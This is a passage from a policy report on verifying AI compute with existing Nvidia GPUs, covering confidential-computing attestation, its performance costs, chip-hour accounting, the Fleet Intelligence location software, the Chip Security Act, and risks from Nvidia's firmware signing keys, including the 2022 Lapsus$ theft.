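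Commercial customers typically check a GPU once, when the virtual machine starts. A compute regime would have to repeat the check, because each signed report describes the GPU only at the moment of signing.

### What Ampere lacks and Blackwell adds

NVIDIA lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, but not Ampere, as the generations that support confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also dates the feature to Hopper. However, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a guide to attestation results, describes a test that accepts either Ampere or Hopper. This probably refers to Ampere cards with the separate security chip, which can attest to their firmware but have no protected mode that would tie that attestation to a particular job.

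On Hopper, the basic protected mode gives a virtual machine only one GPU. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode that it says covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode does not encrypt traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it works only on air-cooled servers with this eight-GPU, four-switch layout, so some Hopper servers already installed cannot use it.

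Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic, but early buyers had to wait for software to use them. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a reply promised the feature for the B200 in a later release. A user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with Nvidia's 590 driver. The software update turned on a security feature in chips that customers already owned, much as a retrofit would.

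| Generation | Largest protected group | Connections between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | None | No protected mode |
| Hopper | 8 GPUs in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted by the hardware |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs in one rack | Inside the protected group |

The leading training runs are far larger than any of these groups. A run on 16,000 H100s would need 2,000 protected groups, and a run on 16,000 Rubin GPUs would still need more than 220. Software could join the groups by having each virtual machine check the others' attestation reports and encrypt the traffic between servers.

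Training across many servers at full speed would be harder with confidential computing. In an ordinary cluster, network cards can read a GPU's memory directly to send its results to another server. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing this, and thought Nvidia might have to change it to make training across many servers efficient.

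With the direct route closed, data has to pass through the CPU, and that connection is slower in protected mode. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured transfers from a CPU to a B300. The usual fast method fell from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11, so a normally slower method became the fastest available, at 15 gigabytes a second. At that speed, moving 10 gigabytes would take about 0.7 seconds instead of 0.2, and a large training run might have to make such transfers at every step.

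### From attestation to a training record

The GPU's report doesn't cover the training program, so evidence about the program has to come from the CPU, which measures the software in the virtual machine. A developer could combine the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements to show where a model came from.

The developer would put its training program into the virtual machine, so that the CPU's signed attestation report included the program's hash. The program would hash the training data as it loaded them, and later the finished weights. It would then sign a statement linking all three hashes, using a key that existed only inside the virtual machine. The report would also include the matching public key, so that the verifier could check the signature.

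The session keys protect the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption that also detects altered or repeated messages, so the server's owner could not secretly replace data on its way to the GPU. The keys disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets.

The developer could give the verifier these hashes without handing over its code, data or weights. But a hash doesn't show whether the program obeyed the rules. Someone the verifier trusts would have to read the code, or the developer would have to run it under a published program that counts operations and reports only the total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests this kind of report could also cover the training data and techniques, and that auditors could test a model without direct access to its weights.

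Some companies have built tools for recording where a model came from. Mithril Security, a French start-up, developed AICert, which uses a security chip in the server to link a model's weights to its training code and data. In December 2024, EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute with Intel and Nvidia, which uses confidential-computing hardware to issue certificates for AI work. Such certificates can help a company reassure its customers, but convincing a rival state is much harder. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms a treaty would need.

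Nvidia designed these protections for the customer's benefit, but in a compute regime the customer may be the party under inspection. Nvidia offers AI companies with dedicated servers a "bare-metal" version of confidential computing, without the usual virtual machine. It says that in this version the AI company's own software and administrators "remain trusted". That is fine if the company only wants to keep the data centre's owner away from its models. A verifier would need a version that also kept the AI company's staff from changing the program after the CPU had measured it.

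Flaws in the training program could cause the same problem. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application vulnerabilities from what its protected containers cover. If a flaw let the developer run other code, the record could still contain the approved program's hash. Training software is complicated and changes often, so finding every such flaw would take a lot of work.

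### The cost of running in protected mode

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services. They compared the speed of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with the protections on and off. Two of their four tests used LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. The last column of the table gives the slowdown as extra computing time for the same work.

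| Model and server | Method | Loss of speed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

The arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed. Most of the delay comes from sending commands and data between the CPU and GPU, and from coordinating the GPUs. LoRA does less arithmetic in each step but needs much of the same communication, so it loses a larger share of its speed.

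Training a large model from scratch might lose less performance, because each step involves so much arithmetic, but traffic between servers could cancel that advantage. Verma and Drean tested only single servers, with one run for each setting. Their figures cover only the protected mode itself, and producing a training record would add some work on top of that.

Petrie and Aarne guessed that AI developers would tolerate verification hardware adding 1–2% to their costs in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. If extra time translates directly into extra cost, all four results exceed 20%.

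The losses are smaller when running trained models with suitable software. Nvidia measured a loss of 1% to 7.5% for a large Qwen model on B300s, using software it had helped to adapt. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil found that the delay between tokens could more than double when a server handled one request at a time with unadapted software. Both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but both sets of results indicate that better software removes much of the loss. Software updates could therefore reduce how much monitoring slows old chips, without any change to the hardware.

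### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a perfect training record covers only what ran in the protected mode. The owner could turn the protections off, restart the GPUs and train a forbidden model, and the record would not include that training. It would also omit anything run on the owner's other chips.

A verifier could narrow the first gap by asking the owner to account for every hour of every declared chip. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, they have 720,000 chip-hours available:

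| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 480,000 | Attested training records |
| Running finished models | 150,000 | Attested records of that work |
| Broken or under repair | 18,000 | Checks by an inspector |
| Unexplained | 72,000 | None |

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the verifier had only the training records, the other 240,000 chip-hours could hide about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. Accounting for the rest of the month reduces that to about 10^23. This is a tenth of the strictest proposed limit on training a new model, 10^24, but it matches the limit Scher and colleagues propose for further training of an existing one. If the owner left the same gap every month, hidden operations could reach the 10^24 limit in ten months.

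An owner with more chips would need much more complete records. With 100,000 H100s, the same 10% gap would allow about 10^25 hidden operations a month. To keep hidden work below 10^23 operations a month, the owner would have to account for 99.9% of its chip-hours.

Owners would also need to provide evidence about idle chips. They could leave these chips in protected mode, running a simple approved program that answered the verifier's challenges every few minutes. Since a reset destroys the session keys, a series of answers that depended on the same key should show that the GPU had stayed in protected mode. NVIDIA already requires users of its confidential containers to put every GPU on a server into protected mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A similar rule would stop an owner from using some of a server's GPUs for declared work and the rest for something else.

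Chip-hours measure time, not useful computing. If an owner claimed that its chips reached 30% of peak speed when they actually reached 40%, the declared work would need only three-quarters of the recorded time. The owner could use the remaining quarter for another job if the verifier relied on the owner's logs, but could not easily do so while an approved program controlled the GPUs.

Cloud companies already collect much of this information. Ansari notes that their billing records include chip-hours and the types of chip each customer uses. He also describes a proposal for cloud companies to issue warnings as a customer's total approaches a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Billing records don't cover companies that run their own data centres, and a customer can divide its work between several cloud companies.

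The accounts also cover only declared chips. If the owner in the example had another 1,000 H100s at a secret site, the owner could use them to exceed the 10^24 limit in a month while every entry in the table remained correct. Attestation can confirm that each declared GPU is genuine, and location checks built on it could help confirm where the GPU is. Finding undeclared chips requires sales records, inspections and intelligence.

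### Verification when the owner has the hardware

Nvidia's protections cover some simple physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the example of someone attaching a device to the connection between the CPU and GPU to copy the data. But the protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken confidential-computing protections.

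An owner who did this could produce false records with valid signatures. The verifier might then be worse off than with no records, because it would accept a false explanation for hours spent on forbidden work.

This is less worrying for a national regulator. In the United States, the company that owns a server is often not the one training the model, so falsifying a record might require both companies to take part. Employees could report it, and a court could order either company to hand over documents. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cloud companies could act as trusted intermediaries within a country. An attested record is a useful domestic check on what an AI developer tells the regulator, though it would not stop every attack.

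Petrie and Aarne think there may be no intermediary that all states would trust to look so closely at their AI programmes. A government could control the data centre, its staff and the local courts. It could also buy a few GPUs of the same model and practise on them for months before touching any it had declared.

Ansari argues that a treaty can rely on hardware that someone could break, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as in international nuclear inspections. A GPU's attestation report might look normal even after someone has opened the server, so a verifier would need seals, inspections or measurements from outside the chip before relying on another state's attested records.

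## What has Nvidia's location-checking software achieved on deployed chips?

Checking where a chip is is much easier than proving what it has computed, and Nvidia already offers location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, that customers can add to GPUs they own. It is the main real example of a retrofit and runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia first presented it as a way to find faults in large groups of GPUs, and a year later as a defence against smuggling.

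### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

In a delay check, a trusted server at a known location measures how long a GPU takes to sign and return a random number. No signal travels faster than light, so the GPU can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip.

Suppose Nvidia sold a GPU to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the trusted server is across the strait in Singapore. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the GPU is within 600 km of the server. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the GPU could be up to 4,500 km away, so it could be in either Johor or Shanghai.

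The check gives only the GPU's maximum distance from the server, because other things besides distance slow the reply. Cables rarely run in a straight line, light travels through glass fibre at only about two-thirds of its full speed, network equipment adds delay, and the GPU needs time to sign. A verifier can lower that maximum by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply. It can also narrow down the location by using servers in several cities, since the GPU must be within range of all of them.

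An owner can make a GPU seem further from the server by delaying its reply, but cannot easily make it seem closer, because that would need a machine near the server that could sign with the GPU's key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

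Estimates of the accuracy vary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a tiny unexplained delay would spoil the result. Parts of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore, so even 20-mile accuracy could leave some doubt about which country a chip was in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a proposed US law, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's version would be roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Any of these levels of accuracy would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, the distinction that matters most for export controls.

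A GPU that is switched off or disconnected from the internet sends no reply, so the server gets no information about its location. The GPU might be in a repair shop or a warehouse, or it might be training a model offline in another country.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, press reports described optional location software that Nvidia planned to offer first for Blackwell chips. Nvidia's own announcement that month focused instead on an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring how customers' GPUs were used and configured, and what errors they had. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could determine where its hardware was.

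Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. It supported the Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, a later update added support for the A100 and two other older GPUs that the software had previously rejected. The update extended monitoring to a generation that first appeared in 2020, without changing the hardware.

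The software provides weaker verification on older chips. NVIDIA's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, limits attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs. On an H100, Fleet Intelligence can report the GPU's identity and condition, but the GPU does not sign those reports. The owner controls the server's operating system and can alter the software, so a verifier would have little protection against a false report.

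The H100's hardware seems able to support signed location checks. Hopper GPUs, including the H100, can already sign attestation reports for confidential computing, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes of delay-based location checks exist on H100s. Nvidia may be able to add signed checks for Hopper in a later update. A100 cards without a separate security chip would be harder to include.

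On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The company said its aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software would let the neoclouds show the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, what GPUs they had and where.

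In its announcement, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which GPU generations it would cover, or what would happen to companies that refused, according to Voltgrid News, so its effect on chips already sold is hard to predict. The outlet interprets the rule as a condition of buying GPUs. If that is right, Nvidia could require customers to install the software on their old GPUs before they could buy new ones, but it would have less influence over companies that had stopped buying.

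Some sellers seem willing to cooperate in return for access to chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval for GPUs. New US rules require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries.

### Does the software check the location or just record it?

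To use Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads information such as power use, temperature, workload and errors, then sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The customer sees the results on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a new server takes one to five minutes to appear there.

On Blackwell and newer GPUs, the service also uses attestation to check the firmware daily or whenever the customer asks. NVIDIA limits this check to servers that are not in confidential-computing mode. A verifier who wanted attested training records from a server would therefore need the separate attestation system for confidential-computing mode.

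It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. When customers add a server, they can assign it to a "compute zone" representing a region or data centre. NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that customers can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. A location recorded this way is only the owner's claim, since an owner could move a server from Johor to Shanghai and leave the coordinates unchanged.

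The service may also measure location independently. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence does this using communication delays, as an Nvidia official had described the year before. The release notes list a "location" field separately from the compute zone's location, which would fit this account. They do not explain where its data comes from. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations for audits.

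Nvidia offers signed inventory reports for audits and regulatory compliance. According to NVIDIA's *Reports*, anyone with Nvidia's public key can confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced a report and that nobody has changed it since. But if a customer had typed in a location, the signature would not prove that it was true. Customers can also limit a report to particular zones, groups of servers or dates, so an auditor would need to check that it covered everything.

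Early versions also gave duplicate serial numbers for some GB200s, a Blackwell product, so an auditor counting GPUs by serial number could have counted too few. An update fixed that bug. Such faults are common in new software, and Nvidia has been fixing them, but an inventory accurate enough for maintenance may still be too unreliable to justify accusing a customer of smuggling.

### How much of the world's stock does it cover?

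Nvidia's figure is more than 100,000 GPUs, but estimates of the world's stock are in H100-equivalents. Nvidia has not published how many of the covered GPUs belong to each generation, so the table shows how many H100-equivalents 100,000 GPUs would be if they were all of one type. It compares them with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and with 40 million, a rough extrapolation for autumn 2026.

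| If every covered GPU were | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| An A100 | About 33,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| An H100 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| A B200 | 250,000 | 1.25% | 0.6% |

Fleet Intelligence therefore probably covers less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Its share of GPUs is similar. Nvidia had sold at least 6.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, and 100,000 would be about 1.5% of those. The share is smaller now because sales have continued. The coverage figure comes from Nvidia, and Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked it.

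The software also covers few chips compared with the scale of smuggling. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing GPUs Nvidia could not find, alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than twice the highest figure in the table.

The new requirement should raise coverage, but it applies to a fairly small share of AI chips. Five American cloud companies and companies in China together owned more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the requirement would cover less than a quarter of it even if every foreign neocloud complied on every GPU.

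That is a serious weakness for an international agreement, but less so for export controls. The requirement targets the type of company through which GPUs may have reached China, and American cloud companies are a less likely route. The number of GPUs covered is also a poor measure of success because, as TecnoAndroid points out, it indicates how widely customers use the software but not how well it prevents diversion.

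### Can it find or stop a smuggled chip?

Fleet Intelligence shows only the servers that customers have enrolled. A smuggler can choose not to install the agent, or remove it with a single command. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the software "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the original opt-in version was unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

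The software could still help an auditor who had sales records. If a neocloud bought 10,000 GPUs and its inventory report listed 9,400, the auditor would know to ask about the other 600. The company might have kept some as spares, sent some for repair, or resold some in China. Someone would have to visit the site to find out, and Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

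The list would also need to include GPUs that had stopped responding. Customers can set Fleet Intelligence to remove servers that have been offline for a chosen period. Nvidia leaves this setting off by default, and removed servers still appear in inventory reports. An auditor could therefore notice that a group of GPUs had gone offline at the same time, which might be the first sign that somebody had moved them.

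Even if a location check placed a GPU in Shanghai, Fleet Intelligence could not stop it from running. The agent can only read information, and NVIDIA says the agent cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. Any penalty would have to come by other means, such as prosecuting the customer or refusing to sell it more GPUs.

Confirming a GPU's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU would pass every location check. The US government's new rules on remote access address this kind of use, which location software cannot detect. Nvidia has said it will apply those rules worldwide.

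Accounts differ on how much Nvidia can see. TechCrunch reported that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". But Nvidia writes that the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia fully manages, and that the service will collect anonymous information about faults across all its users. Jacobs thought Nvidia would be able to see GPUs in places where they were not permitted. The accounts may differ because Nvidia stores each customer's inventory but does not examine it without the customer's involvement. A customer would have to trust Nvidia to keep to that arrangement. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia left open whether it would share the data with BIS outside audits.

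### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips remain in authorised locations. The act was still a proposal when Nvidia announced its own requirement on 30 November 2026.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, lists delay-based checks as one way to comply. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A data centre without an internet connection could instead use on-site audits or inventories, or a certificate from an American-headquartered company that kept secure control of the chips. These alternatives could also work for GPUs that are switched off or too old to sign a reply.

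It is uncertain whether the Act would apply to chips already sold. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies could add location checks through a software update, so GPUs already in use would not need new hardware. But if the law applied only to new exports, those GPUs would remain outside the system, except perhaps when an owner resold or moved one. If the law also covered past exports, the seller would need the cooperation of owners who had already paid for their chips and might not want to install the update.

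The Act also does not require offline licensing. Under its own terms, it may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that would "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this an explicit ban, but the passage it quotes only limits what the Act requires, so a company could apparently still choose to add such a mechanism.

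Nvidia has campaigned against mandatory controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system. Nvidia is partly concerned that a feature built for a government could also let attackers in. Critics of the Act have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that let law enforcement read private messages. The government abandoned the chip after strong opposition.

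The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check would have no access to a customer's data or computations and would not need new hardware. It adds that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and has argued that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that such software is unacceptable in principle, although a requirement in a sales contract differs from a legal one.

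Technology and semiconductor trade associations have made more practical objections, writing that location checks were untested and needed years of further review, including tests "at a global deployment scale". They also said that many data centres had no internet connection, and one association warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Supporters respond that it is circular to oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it, and that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. They also argue that reliable checks would let the United States export more chips to trusted partners.

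Nvidia has installed Fleet Intelligence's monitoring agent on more than 100,000 GPUs of several generations, which partly answers the objection about scale. The company has not published evidence of how accurately the system locates those GPUs or how well it works when an owner tries to deceive it.

Supporters of the Act reassure customers that the chip's owner would control the location software, but that control would also let the owner remove it. A law could punish customers for removing it, or require sellers to investigate when a chip stopped reporting its location, but neither would have much effect on a buyer in China who had obtained the chip illegally.

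### Why China suspects a backdoor

According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator raised concerns with Nvidia that location features could give the United States a backdoor into secure systems, which Nvidia firmly denies. When it announced the monitoring software in December 2025, Nvidia also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so a suspicious customer can check what information it collects. Customers can also save a sample of the output locally before sending anything. This is better evidence than a denial, but it covers only the agent. It does not let a Chinese customer examine the GPU's firmware or find out what happens to the data on Nvidia's servers.

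Even without a backdoor, the data Fleet Intelligence normally sends could be sensitive, because power use and workload can reveal when a company starts a large training run and how many GPUs it is using. In defending the Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that such operational data are far more intrusive than a chip's approximate location.

A location check needs only the GPU's identity, its signed reply and the time the reply took. A treaty could therefore use a much simpler agent than Nvidia's, one that doesn't read power or workload. China would probably still object if the replies went to an American company's servers, but each side could run its own servers, or the two could appoint another country to run them. Both could then time the same GPU's replies without sharing information about its work.

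## Can other parties trust firmware that only the vendor can sign?

Even if China ran its own servers for location checks, the GPUs would answer them using firmware that only Nvidia can sign. Offline licensing and attestation depend on Nvidia's signature too. A verifier using any of these retrofits has to trust Nvidia to keep its signing keys secret, sign nothing harmful, and keep signing updates for as long as the chips work. In 2022, hackers stole signing secrets that Nvidia used for a different purpose.

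### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

Nvidia confirmed that a cybersecurity incident had affected its computer systems on 23 February 2022, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. The next day, an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. The group said it had had administrator access for about a week and had copied a terabyte of data, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). If so, the intrusion probably began earlier and Nvidia noticed it on 23 February.

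Lapsus$ released about 20 gigabytes as proof. Nvidia acknowledged that the attackers had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, but did not confirm that they had taken a terabyte. Arghire's *NVIDIA Confirms Employee Credentials Stolen in Cyberattack* reported that the company found no evidence of ransomware. Have I Been Pwned counted credentials for 71,355 employees. Nvidia had about 20,000 staff at the time, so KitGuru thought the list probably included old and duplicate accounts.

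The leaked files included source code for Nvidia's data-centre GPU drivers and configuration files for the Hopper generation, which had not yet gone on sale. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* called the theft a national security disaster, mainly because Chinese chip designers could learn from the files. Lapsus$ also claimed to have "everything about Falcon", which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* describes as a type of small controller found in all Nvidia GPUs, with security among its jobs. But extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. According to SemiAnalysis, someone who once demanded $100 million for stolen AMD chip designs had only incomplete and unusable files.

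Lapsus$ first asked for money, then told Nvidia to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30-series gaming cards. Nvidia refused, and the group leaked employees' credentials, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. On 1 March, Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia make its GPU drivers open source "from now on and forever", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*.

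By 5 March, the group had also released two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. It must have released the matching secret keys as well, because a certificate alone cannot sign anything. Security researcher Bill Demirkapi drew attention to the certificates, and within hours another researcher, Florian Roth, found malware signed with one of them. The malware included copies of Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory.

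### Why Windows still accepted expired certificates

Both certificates had expired years earlier. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022) lists one as valid from September 2011 to September 2014 and the other from 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018.

Windows could accept them because Microsoft had made an exception for old drivers. Under Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy*, Windows 10 from version 1607 onwards normally loads a new driver into the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, only if Microsoft has signed it. The exception allowed drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, and Nvidia's newer certificate was issued two days before that date.

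Software can remain trusted after its signing certificate expires, as long as a timestamp proves it was signed while the certificate was valid. Windows required a timestamp for certificates issued after 29 July 2015 but not for older ones, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, so criminals could sign new malware in 2022 with a certificate that had expired in 2014. Microsoft's exceptions for older certificates applied to Windows 10 too, although *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* describes this as a danger to older Windows systems.

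Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* noted that if Microsoft revoked the certificates, some genuine old Nvidia drivers might stop working. The security company Sophos later described a leaked Nvidia certificate as revoked, but pointed out that revocation happens only after someone notices the abuse and tells Microsoft.

Microsoft kept trusting this whole class of certificates by default until April 2026, four years after the leak. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) gives the theft of software publishers' credentials as one reason for the change. Even now, Windows blocks the old drivers only after a computer has been used for 100 hours and restarted several times without loading a driver that the new rule would block. An allow list also keeps some widely used old drivers working. Owners can turn the rule off by following the instructions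 in Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, so it would not constrain an owner who wanted to deceive a verifier.

### Driver certificates and firmware keys

The leaked certificates did not give anyone control of a GPU's firmware, because the GPU checks its firmware against a different key, which Nvidia builds into the chip's start-up protections. Windows checks the certificates before loading drivers, and Microsoft can change that check with an update. Most AI servers run Linux, so Windows' exception for old drivers does not affect them.

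| Stolen item | What a thief could do with it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Driver certificate and its secret key | Make malware look like an Nvidia driver | Microsoft updates Windows to reject it |
| Nvidia's firmware signing key | Run altered firmware on a GPU, such as a version with no licence check | Nvidia revokes the key on chips that support this |
| A regulator's licence key | Issue unlimited licences | Nvidia signs new firmware containing a different regulator's key |
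| Source code and design documents | Look for flaws or copy the design | Nvidia repairs flaws as people find them |

There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ took Nvidia's firmware keys. Nvidia did not publish a full list of what it had lost, but neither its statements nor the press reports mention those keys. An anonymous user of TechPowerUp's forum who looked through the files found a signing program and doubted that the keys were there, but said they had not looked closely. Lapsus$ was trying to put pressure on Nvidia, so it would probably have advertised a firmware key if it had one, whereas a government that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

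A thief who stole the H100's firmware signing key could sign a version that skipped the licence check, and the chip would accept it as genuine. Rollback protection would not prevent this, because the thief could give the altered firmware a high version number. Attestation might reveal the altered firmware, because its measurement would not be on Nvidia's list, but not if the thief could also falsify the report.

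The stolen key would therefore be most useful on chips that no longer report to anyone. Suppose a state installed licensing firmware on its H100s, then moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. Their licences should run out within days or weeks, but with the stolen key, the state could keep them running for years.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's limit on mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum is a rare example of a vendor deliberately restricting what its own chips can compute. In 2021, people were buying gaming cards to mine Ethereum, and gamers struggled to find any. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 that February with a feature called Lite Hash Rate, which halved the speed of Ethereum mining. Nvidia extended it to all its gaming GPUs later that year. According to TechSpot, the company enforced the limit in firmware.

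Lapsus$ offered a way around the limiter for $10, then raised the price to $1 million. Tom's Hardware questioned why a group with a working bypass would also demand that Nvidia remove the limit. Soon afterwards, in May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that let most of the limited cards mine at full speed. The RTX 3060 had been on sale for about 14 months. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

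Nvidia was evidently willing to restrict its products when it saw a commercial reason, and the restriction held for about a year against cryptocurrency miners who could make money by breaking it. But Nvidia built the limiter into new cards rather than adding it to cards already sold. A limit on AI chips would also need to last much longer, and a government trying to unlock them could spend far more than the miners did.

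The limiter also gave hackers a reason to attack Nvidia. If the company's signature could switch off a country's AI chips, its signing keys would be a much more attractive target. Lapsus$ claimed not to work for any government, and it still stole source code, credentials and certificates. Such thefts are not unusual, and the security company Venafi compares this one to breaches at Adobe in 2012 and Opera in 2013.

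### Hidden functions and missing updates

A company can protect a signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. An attacker may still be able to use the key without stealing it. Petrie warns that someone could get an employee at the chip maker to introduce a backdoor or produce altered firmware. That firmware would have a genuine signature, and there would be no key theft to detect.

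Nvidia itself could also sign harmful firmware, perhaps because the US government had ordered it to. A Chinese owner might fear a hidden function that copied its data or stopped its chips during a crisis, and China's regulator has already suggested something similar. A Chinese verifier would also worry that the firmware on American chips might be designed to send false reports. Nvidia's signature does not rule out either possibility.

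Publishing a design does not remove this suspicion. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Experts could study both, but a subtle weakness is hard to spot in a finished design. Aarne and Petrie think such weaknesses might be even harder to find in physical protections, because the science behind them is less established than cryptography.

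Third, Nvidia might stop issuing updates. It might decide that updating a ten-year-old GPU is no longer worth the expense, or the US government might forbid it to supply updates to a particular country. The chips would keep running their last firmware, but nobody else could fix a newly discovered flaw.

Offline licensing would make the loss of updates more serious. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so only Nvidia can change it. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key after Nvidia had stopped signing updates could issue licences indefinitely. If the regulator lost the key and had no copy, honest owners' chips would stop working once their remaining licences ran out.

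### Which remedies work on chips already sold?

Nvidia could adopt some protections for its existing chips without changing the hardware, but none deals with all three dangers.

| Remedy | Stolen firmware key | Hidden function signed by Nvidia | End of updates | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key revocation | Helps once someone discovers the theft | No help | No help | H100, but not A100 cards without the separate security chip |
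| Splitting the signing key between several parties | Makes a future theft harder | Helps only if Nvidia has kept no full copy | Helps if the others can sign without Nvidia | Possible in principle |
| Published source code | Little help | Makes a hidden function harder to conceal | Outsiders could write a repair but not sign it | Possible if Nvidia agrees |
| Outside audit | Can check how Nvidia stores and uses the key | May find a hidden function | No help | Possible for firmware, harder for the hardware |

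#### Key revocation

Before Nvidia revokes a signing key, the chip must already trust another one, or it could not accept new firmware. The H100 supports revocation, but Nvidia's product brief does not give the number of spare keys.

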